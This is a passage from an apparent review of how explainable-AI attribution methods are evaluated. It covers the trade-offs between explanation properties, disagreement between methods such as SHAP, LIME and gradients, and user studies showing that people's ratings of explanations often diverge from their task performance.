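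Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. More complete explanations improved participants' understanding and made them more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them, even though a single feature should be easier to follow than a set of trees.

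The evidence that completeness matters more than soundness is weak, because the study had only 17 participants split into four groups. The group that did best received explanations that were both complete and sound, so we can't tell from its scores which property helped. Participants who saw more of the system also had more information to use in making correct statements about it. The stronger finding is that longer explanations did not confuse participants, although the researchers had feared they would.

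Whether people can use the extra detail may depend on how it is presented. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of a model's training data. Seeing all the detail at once did not consistently help participants critique the system better than seeing a summary. When participants could reveal the detail step by step, they took in much more of it and reported about as much mental effort as people who saw summaries. Participants still found summaries more comfortable.

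### Optimizing an explanation for chosen properties

Most explanation methods follow a fixed procedure, and researchers measure the properties of the result afterwards. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, reverse the order. Their method, POE, starts with a formula for the loss, or shortfall, on each property and searches for the explanation *E* with the smallest weighted total:

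minimise *λ₁ · loss₁(E) + λ₂ · loss₂(E) + …*

The user sets the weights *λ*. Tadesse and colleagues consider faithfulness, stability, smoothness (similar features get similar attributions) and complexity. They say an explanation can't be best on all four unless the model is linear, but these properties can conflict even for a linear model. For the model 3*x₁* + *x₂*, the faithful attributions are (3, 1) everywhere, so they are perfectly stable. But the paper's complexity loss adds up the sizes of the attributions, so it is lowest when every attribution is zero.

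They compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that, like POE, handle several properties. They used simple mathematical functions for which they could work out the best possible trade-offs. SmoothGrad and LIME often fell short of those trade-offs. For an exponential function, changing their settings sometimes made the explanations both less faithful and less stable. In those cases, a better method could have improved both properties.

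SmoothGrad can make explanations less faithful to the gradient without making them more stable. For a function that adds up the cubes of its inputs, the gradient for each feature is 3*x²*. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random noise, which gives 3*x²* + 3*δ²* if the noise has variance *δ²*. Every attribution moves away from the true gradient by the same amount, so the differences between explanations don't change and stability doesn't improve. An evaluator who tried only SmoothGrad might blame the lost faithfulness on a conflict between faithfulness and stability, when the method caused it.

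Direct optimization can show the size of the conflict in the lender's switching model, but can't remove it. Using Tadesse and colleagues' formulas for faithfulness and stability, a weight of 0.8 on faithfulness and 0.2 on stability gives the compromise in the table above, (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). Equal weights give (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). This removes 80 percent of the jump between the two applicants' explanations, but the infidelity is 0.16, which is 64 percent of what it would be if both applicants received the same explanation. Equal weights don't guarantee an even compromise, because the result also depends on the scale of each formula.

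A designer can instead set a minimum for one property and optimize another. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure by Nguyen and Martínez that finds the fewest features an explanation can keep while the error stays within a chosen limit. Subhash and colleagues also discuss work by Balagopalan and colleagues, who found that making explanations equally faithful for different groups can lower overall faithfulness, and who suggest that it may be better to maximize faithfulness for the group with the least faithful explanations. A lender that did this might give slightly less faithful explanations on average, but it could not raise its average by neglecting a small group of applicants.

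## How researchers and practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Most data scientists run several existing methods on the same prediction and have to pick one if the results differ. Few set weights for each property and search for the best explanation. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often run into explanations that disagreed.

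One participant described two explanations of the same refused loan. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards refusing the loan, and in the second it counted towards granting it. The participant would have trusted the model's prediction after seeing the first explanation, but not the second.

### What counts as disagreement

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. Interviewees instead looked at which features ranked highest (21 people), whether each feature counted for or against the outcome (19), the order of the top features (18), and how particular features, such as salary and credit score, ranked against each other (16).

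Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The two simplest compare the top *k* features of two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

rank agreement = (number of features in the same position in both lists) / *k*.

*Sign agreement* counts the shared features that have the same direction in both explanations, and *signed rank agreement* counts those that have the same position as well. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features the user chooses. *Rank correlation* runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

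For the refused loan, the measured agreement between the two explanations depends on the measure and on *k*, the number of top features compared. The delinquency and the inquiries have the largest Shapley values, while the short history and high utilization have the largest effects when problems are corrected one at a time. With *k* = 2, the lists share no features, so feature agreement is 0. With *k* = 4, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, because each list contains all four problems and all of them raise the score, but rank agreement is still 0 because no problem has the same rank in both lists.

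Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets: criminal records, German credit records, news articles and photographs. The criminal records came from COMPAS, a commercial system that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For a neural network trained on these records, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the input features in opposite orders.

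Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would score 5/7, or about 0.71, on average. That is just below the 0.75 cutoff they used for notable disagreement. The news articles were a harder test because each had many more features (its words). For the top 11 words, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

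The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of a picture, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely a method divides the picture. That is plausible, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from scoring pixels instead of segments.

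### How participants chose

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. The paper's 2024 journal version reports that 68 percent of responses called the explanations mostly or completely different. The paper doesn't make clear how typical the pairs were. The main text says the researchers chose cases with high disagreement, but an appendix says they chose those with the highest rank correlation, which would mean the most agreement.

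Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it, but Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in only 7 percent. They answered "it depends" in 38 percent of cases.

Participants gave three main kinds of reasons for choosing one explanation over another. In 33 percent of cases, they preferred a method because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In 32 percent, one explanation fitted their intuition better. In 23 percent, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model, so an explanation chosen because it fits someone's intuition may be plausible without being faithful to the model.

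Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants handled disagreements in their own work. Nineteen people answered, and 14 of them had encountered them. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way of deciding, and two said they would measure faithfulness. The paper's summary says that 86 percent of respondents used ad hoc rules or were uncertain, but that percentage covers only the 14 people who had encountered disagreements.

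One of the more useful reasons for answering "it depends" came from a participant who would choose according to whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline individual or to know how the model behaved on cases very similar to the defendant's. Later work supports this answer, because many of the methods compute different things.

### Why methods disagree when each works as designed

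Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular attribution methods all do a version of the same job. Each finds a simple linear model *g* that imitates the complicated model *f* near the input *x*, and reports the weights of *g* as the explanation. Formally, each method chooses *g* to

minimise the average over *ξ* of loss(*f*, *g*, *x*, *ξ*),

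where *ξ* is a random alteration of the input and the loss measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the altered input. The methods differ in which alterations they consider (the *neighbourhood*) and in whether *g* has to match the model's output or its slope.

| Method | Alterations to the input | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | vanishingly small random noise | slope |
| SmoothGrad | random noise of a chosen size | slope |
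| C-LIME | random noise of a chosen size | output |
| Gradient × Input | shrinks all features together, very slightly | slope |
| Integrated Gradients | shrinks all features together, by any amount down to zero | slope |
| LIME | sets random groups of features to zero, with LIME's own weighting of the groups | output |
| KernelSHAP | sets random groups of features to zero, with weights from the Shapley formula | output |
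| Occlusion | changes one feature at a time | output |

The framework doesn't cover every method. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, for instance, fall outside it.

Methods in the table can disagree even about a linear model. For example, a model might compute the risk score 3*x₁* + *x₂* for an applicant with *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 6. The first three methods return the weights, (3, 1). The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, (3, 6). Both explanations are correct, but the first ranks *x₁* higher because changing it by one unit has more effect, while the second ranks *x₂* higher because it contributed more to this applicant's score.

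The two kinds of explanation can even give the same feature opposite signs. Suppose the lender records income in thousands of pounds above or below the average, and each extra thousand lowers the risk score by 0.2. For an applicant who earns £10,000 less than average, the weight is −0.2, but the weight times the value is −0.2 × −10 = 2. The weight is negative because a higher income would lower the score, and the product is positive because this applicant's low income raised it. Someone who read both numbers as "the effect of income" would think one of the methods had failed.

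This accounts for a pattern in the tests by Krishna and colleagues. On the tabular data, vanilla gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently agreed poorly.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for linear explanations of models that aren't linear. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve across all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least *d*. This is because every linear explanation has an error of at least *d* on some input, and a neighbourhood can always be chosen to include that input. The theorem doesn't show that this neighbourhood matters in practice, since the input might be unrealistic, such as an applicant with an impossible record.

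In the loan example, though, both neighbourhoods matter. Occlusion, which here means correcting one problem at a time with the approved profile as the reference, had lower infidelity than the Shapley values for single corrections but higher infidelity when three problems were corrected at once.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model whenever the model is simple enough for *g* to copy exactly. For features that vary continuously, such as income, SmoothGrad, vanilla gradients and C-LIME satisfy this rule because they return the weights of a linear model. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how the model responds to changes in its features. But someone who wants to know what contributed most to a particular score needs each weight multiplied by its feature's value, and the rule would lead them to the wrong methods. The rule is therefore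 useful only after someone has decided what the explanation is for.

The choice of test also largely determines which explanation method scores best. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. They found the same pattern with home equity loan applications. Each group did best under the kind of alteration most like the one it uses to produce its explanations.

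*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a few checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same reference values, and treat missing features in the same way. The user should also estimate how much of the difference comes from approximation error. These checks would remove many apparent conflicts, but not the one in the loan example, where both calculations are exact and use the same score and approved profile, yet their top-two lists share no features.

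*GRANITE* (2026) attributes such conflicts mainly to interactions and correlations between features. It proposes dividing the data into regions where these have little influence and explaining each region separately. If the lender compared the refused applicant only with people who also had a short history, high utilization would always add 4 points. The Shapley values and the one-at-a-time corrections would then both be 4, 3 and 2.5. But the short history would disappear from the explanation, because everyone in the region has one.

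### Whether agreement shows that an explanation is correct

Another response is to change the model so that the conflict doesn't arise. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to predict accurately and to get similar explanations from two methods, vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients. In outline, training minimised

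(1 − *λ*) · prediction error + *λ* · disagreement between the two explanations,

where a larger *λ* puts more weight on agreement. They measured disagreement with two kinds of correlation, one comparing the numbers and the other comparing the ranks.

With *λ* = 0.5 on a dataset of Californian house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87 to 96 percent on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy fell as agreement rose, but by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity. The networks also remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets, which matters because a lender willing to accept a linear model's accuracy could use one instead.

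Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the methods might now agree on worthless explanations. They had no correct explanations to compare with, so they added random "junk" features to the data and counted how often a junk feature appeared in the top five. The share fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1 to less than 1 percent for SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset.

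This rules out the worst outcome but is a weak test of correctness, because an explanation could leave out every junk feature and still put the useful ones in the wrong order. The researchers also did not test whether people made better judgements with the new explanations, which they say remains to be seen.

The training seems to work partly by making the networks more nearly linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that this wasn't enough by itself, since another technique made networks about as close to linear but hardly improved agreement. Based on the result by Han and colleagues, one reason may be that some methods return a linear model's weights while others return the weights times the feature values, and the two can rank features differently.

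Researchers differ on how much weight to give agreement between methods. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares rules and attributions from several methods side by side, treats agreement as a practical indicator that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely before acting on a prediction. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, also considers strong disagreement a warning sign, but notes that methods that agree closely can be "jointly wrong". Nauta and colleagues found ten papers that measured agreement between methods, and classed this measure as a test of coherence rather than correctness.

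The doubts seem justified, because agreement is good evidence only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, and many of them would make the same one. In the income example from Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly, but neither shows whether a raise would help the applicant.

Consensus training has a more modest benefit, whether or not agreement is evidence of truth. When every method gives much the same explanation of a lender's model, the lender has less freedom to pick the notice it prefers. If the explanations agree because the model has fewer interactions between features, applicants can also use the notice more easily, since correcting a problem will have roughly the effect that the notice implies.

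### What researchers and practitioners check

Published research offers practitioners limited guidance. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and 181 of them (58 percent) measured explanation quality with a formula. Of those 181 papers, 129 covered only one or two of the twelve properties, and three covered five or more. Only about 5 percent of the 312 tested explanations on experts in the relevant field. The share relying only on examples fell somewhat over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent.

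In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 percent proposed a new method, but only 11 percent formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. Faithfulness evaluations were the most common kind, appearing in 56 percent of the papers, while user studies appeared in 11 percent.

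The two reviews aren't comparable, so they don't show that user studies have halved since 2020. Nauta and colleagues covered twelve conferences and counted only papers that introduced a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. They also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer questions about each paper. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88 percent. An error rate of around 12 percent could seriously distort a figure as low as 11 percent, though it matters much less for one like 77 percent.

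Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. People could give several reasons for their choice of method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and 10 that it had rigorous research behind it.

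Their ways of checking the results varied just as much:

| How respondents checked explanations | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran user studies | 11.8% |

The most common check is to compare an explanation with expert knowledge. This tests only whether the explanation is plausible, so it has the same weakness as the intuitive choices in the study by Krishna and colleagues.

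Of the 34 people surveyed, 15 (44.1 percent) reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number said they found it hard to explain the results to users. Still, 26 thought the methods had helped their project moderately or significantly. They may be right, since an explanation can help find a bug merely by prompting someone to look at a suspicious feature. But Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that in earlier research some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

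### How scores become a ranking

A practitioner might hope to avoid these problems by looking up which method came first in a published comparison. But if a comparison covers several properties, someone has to combine the results. Suppose three methods, X, Y and Z, finish in these orders:

| Property | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | X | Y | Z |
| Stability | Y | Z | X |
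| Compactness | Z | X | Y |

If explanation method X beats Y on faithfulness and compactness, Y beats Z on faithfulness and stability, and Z beats X on stability and compactness, then every method loses to another on two of the three properties. Choosing the method that is better on most properties therefore gives no overall winner, a pattern voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox.

Awarding two points for first place and one for second doesn't help, because each method gets three points. If faithfulness counts double, X wins with five points, ahead of Y with four and Z with three. With the same measurements, doubling the weight on stability instead makes Y the winner, and doubling the weight on compactness makes Z the winner.

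The result also depends on which competitors are included. Compared with Y alone, X wins on two of three properties, and the inventor of X could truthfully publish that result without mentioning Z.

A method that came first on every property would win with any weights, but large comparisons do run into conflicts. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues that ranks explanation methods for pictures and three-dimensional data. According to *Position* (2026), a separate paper from the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues, LATEC covers 17 methods and 20 measures in 7,560 combinations and shows that conflicting measures produce unreliable rankings.

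Klein and colleagues checked whether their rankings depended on the settings of the explanation methods, and found that the top five performed robustly under other reasonable settings. They also report how well the measures of each criterion agree. This helps readers use the rankings, because a method that ranks first on most measures deserves more confidence than one that ranks first only when conflicting results are averaged.

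Conflicts also arise when researchers compare models instead of explanation methods. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an image classifier to identify three types of brain tumour from 3,064 scan images of 233 patients. One version had ordinary training. The other was also trained to keep its heat maps consistent, so that flipping or cropping a scan would flip or crop the map in the same way. The researchers used Grad-CAM to explain both versions.

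| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest point lies inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | consistency |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | consistency |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | consistency |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | ordinary |
| Iterative removal of regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | tie |

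The first two measures compare the heat maps with outlines that radiologists drew around the tumours. The other three test faithfulness by restoring or removing parts of the scan in order of importance, and their results conflict. For meningioma, one type of tumour, ordinary training scored better on insertion, while consistency training scored better on deletion and iterative removal.

Counting wins would favor the model with consistency training, which does better on three measures, worse on one and the same on another. Without the two measures of location, each model would do better on one measure and they would tie on the third. Adding a second measure of the same property has the same effect as giving that property more weight, even if nobody intended it.

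The outlines are also a poor guide to what the classifier uses. Earlier research on the same scans found that a model can identify a tumour's type from parts of the image outside the tumour, partly because of how the slices were selected.

The experiment is small, with one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. The differences in insertion and deletion are also no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so they are weak evidence that different models really do better on the two measures. The gains in location are clearer. Akter and colleagues conclude only that these gains don't establish a gain in faithfulness, and that researchers should report the two separately.

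## What tests with people measure

Studies that test explanations with people ask them to do quite different things. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists what user studies typically measure: how well people perform a task with the explanations, whether they know when to trust the model, and how much they say they understand and trust it. Another common test is a *proxy task*, a simplified task such as guessing the model's output. A refusal notice could do well on one test and badly on another. For example, applicants might be satisfied with it but still correct the wrong entry on their credit record.

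### Guessing the model's output

If an explanation helps someone understand a model, it should help them predict what the model will do. In a *forward* test, people see an input and predict the model's output. In a *counterfactual* test, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

These tests are easy to design badly. LIME's explanations, for instance, include an estimate of the model's output, so a participant could read off the answer. If the model is usually right, participants can also score well by working out the right answer themselves and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems. In their forward test, students saw explanations of some cases and predicted the model's output for others. In both of their tests, the model was right about only half the cases.

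Thirty-two undergraduates took part in 39 tests. The tests used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, a student predicted the model's outputs, saw explanations from one of five methods, and predicted the same outputs again. Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The table gives the results for the income model. Before seeing explanations, students predicted its outputs correctly about 71 percent of the time.

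| Explanation | Average rating | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| All the other methods in this table combined | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly always leads to the same output) | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary (step-by-step changes that reverse the output) | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | 4.20 | +1.7 |

Only LIME's improvement was statistically significant. The combined explanation had the second-highest rating and the smallest improvement. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, the prototype method improved predictions in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. That result and LIME's were the only significant ones out of 20 comparisons, and one in 20 would be significant by chance if no explanation helped.

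Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings of explanations predicted whether a student would answer correctly. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with somewhere between a 2.9-point fall and a 5.2-point rise in the chance of a correct answer. That range includes a useful relationship, which they don't claim to have ruled out. For the income model, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest improvement, so choosing by rating would have picked the best method.

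### The same explanations in a real task

Users rarely want to guess a model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a guessing task carry over to a real decision. They showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong about six.

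In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. For half the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both types of explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

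| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Guessing task: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar meals when guessing and the list of ingredients when deciding for themselves. In each task, they also trusted the AI more with the explanation they preferred. When deciding for themselves, they followed the AI's mistakes more often with the list of ingredients, even though they preferred it, and nothing in the guessing task would have predicted this.

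Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's decision, but when making their own decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the guessing task. That fits the theory, although the sample was small.

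The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. Still, the experiments covered only one topic, and each person saw three mistakes with each type of explanation. Across all 24 meals, the two types of explanation led to about the same accuracy.

People working alone were right 46 percent of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation raised this to 68 percent, and adding explanations raised it to 74 percent. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have done slightly better than the average person with explanations.

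### Newer studies of ratings and performance

Later experiments also found that people preferred the less useful explanation. *Graphionale* (2026) compared showing a language model's reasons as text with showing them as a graph. In verbal reasoning problems, the graph made people less likely to trust the model too much and better at correcting its mistakes, but they rated it 0.76 points lower than text for satisfaction. In visual puzzles, the graph made people worse at judging when to trust the model, but they rated it 0.74 points higher. People found the graph more demanding in both cases, so a dislike of effort can't be the whole reason for their ratings.

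*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found a similar conflict with software that predicts the outcomes of business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved people's performance but got the lowest satisfaction ratings (3.41 and 3.19 in the two groups). Rule-based explanations got the highest (3.80 and 3.61).

In other studies, ratings hardly changed when performance did. The method in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) helped people spot a model's mistakes and decide faster, but did not significantly change their trust, their satisfaction or how helpful they found the explanations. That may be an advantage, because people became more accurate without trusting an unfamiliar system more.

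*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) showed people how their feedback had changed an AI agent's behaviour. Some saw the change in the situation where they had given the feedback, others in a situation chosen to make the change stand out, and others in a random one. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups. People who saw the chosen situations were the most willing to let the agent act for them, and their final agents scored highest. But people who saw the original situation were the most likely to say the explanations had helped them see the effect of their feedback.

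Explanations can still be useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Its reanalysis of an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive text found that all three types of explanation reliably helped. Ratings are also useful because they show what people are likely to choose and keep using. But *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports one comparison in which people's ratings of a system's explainability correlated strongly with their trust in it and only modestly with their accuracy.

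### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can also affect people simply because it is there. The idea goes back to an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush), and others an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The paper calls the empty reason *placebic*, after the placebos used in medical trials. It counts the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

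| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The table gives only weak evidence for the claim, common in popular accounts, that any reason works as well as a good one, and only for small favours. The first two groups had 15 people each, so the difference between 60 and 93 percent is five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this criticism in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) and calculates that chance could plausibly explain the apparent difference between small and large favours. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes repeated parts of the experiment with different reasons and did not get the same result. People agreed less often when the reason was merely that the experimenter didn't want to wait, which suggests they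 were listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen at the University of Tulsa applied the idea to AI in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). In the first of their two experiments, an AI assistant taught people chess tactics by recommending a move whenever they made a mistake in practice. One group got no explanation, a second got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful, or *actionable*, ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then took a test with more puzzles and no help. After removing unfinished and careless attempts, the researchers had practice results from 102 people and test results from 70. Their score rewarded solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves.

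| Explanations | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People given empty explanations did significantly better during practice than people given none, but significantly worse in the test than people given useful ones. An evaluation that stopped after the practice puzzles would have favoured the empty explanations, even though they taught people nothing.

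Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. One group received empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. Another received useful ones, such as that the person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase their monthly payments. A third received none. In the test, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for empty explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between useful and none was not. However, the useful group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups.

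Neither experiment found that people were more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none. The researchers had expected them to be, and the summary of the chess paper says that they were. In the chess experiment, none of the ratings differed significantly between the three groups. In the pension experiment, people were equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. The experiments show that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, but not that people will be pleased with any explanation they get.

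The ratings in the pension experiment partly reflected how well people had done. Participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and filled in the survey afterwards. Those with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session and rated the explanations as more helpful.

Empty explanations may raise trust more than they raise satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues describe a small study by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which empty explanations raised trust in a food recommender about as much as real ones. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, people also trusted the AI more when it gave explanations. That experiment had no empty explanations, so the increase might have come from the explanations' content or simply from their presence.

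### Data scientists who misread their tools

Most of these participants were lay people, and experts might be better judges of explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who are among the main users of explanation methods. They planted common faults in census data on incomes. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so that being 38 appeared to raise income. They gave 11 data scientists the data, a model trained on it and a tool that displayed either SHAP values or a generalized additive model, which is an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

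The researchers looked for six problems, and the participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, even though any expression of doubt counted as noticing. Four noticed the problem with age. One participant who saw the spike at 38 didn't know the reason for it but decided it "makes sense". On average, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

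Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but no less confidence in the explanations, and they were about as willing to put the model into use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. For each type of chart, at most 6 percent accurately described what the scores meant, and about half didn't understand the scores at all.

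People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. People who were more confident that they understood the charts also did better on questions about them, with a correlation of 0.49. A high rating from one of these data scientists was therefore some evidence of understanding, but many confident people were still wrong. The results may not apply to doctors or loan officers, who know their subject well but may know little about machine learning.

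### The case for and against user studies

Nauta and colleagues collect several objections to evaluating explanations with people. Studies take time and money, and their results are hard to compare or repeat. Many rely on online platforms that critics consider poorly regulated and say pay workers badly. Changing a few settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test with people. Early user tests may also lead researchers to abandon a good idea before they have developed it.

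A more basic objection is that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which puts methods that represent the model more accurately at a disadvantage. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best heat maps for pictures of animals and named the body parts they considered important for recognizing each animal. Some of their choices were strongly correlated with the parts they had named, such as an elephant's trunk. The choices show what people expected to see, but not whether the classifier used the trunk.

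The same survey shows why results are hard to compare. The three explanation methods produced heat maps in such different styles that people in a pilot test were confused, so the researcher redrew them in one format. Without the pilot, the survey might have measured which drawing style people liked.

The objection about expectations applies mainly to ratings. When people have to make decisions, a persuasive but misleading explanation should lower their scores when the model is wrong, as the lists of ingredients did. Formulas also need checking against people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim argued. For example, a formula that rewards brevity would have given the worst score to the longest explanation of the music recommender, which people understood best. But tests with people can't replace tests of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights shows.

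Using language models in place of human participants would make tests cheaper, but it isn't clear what the results would mean. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models judged cases correctly 47.9 percent of the time with real explanations, 45.8 percent with empty ones and 45.0 percent with none. The differences were not statistically significant. The explanations might have been poor, or language models might simply not need them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation.

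### Designing a sound study

The experiments on meals, chess and pensions suggest four requirements for a study of whether explanations help people:

- *A group without explanations.* Most of the improvement in the experiment on meals came from the AI's recommendation. If the researchers had compared people who had explanations only with people working alone, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points instead of 6.
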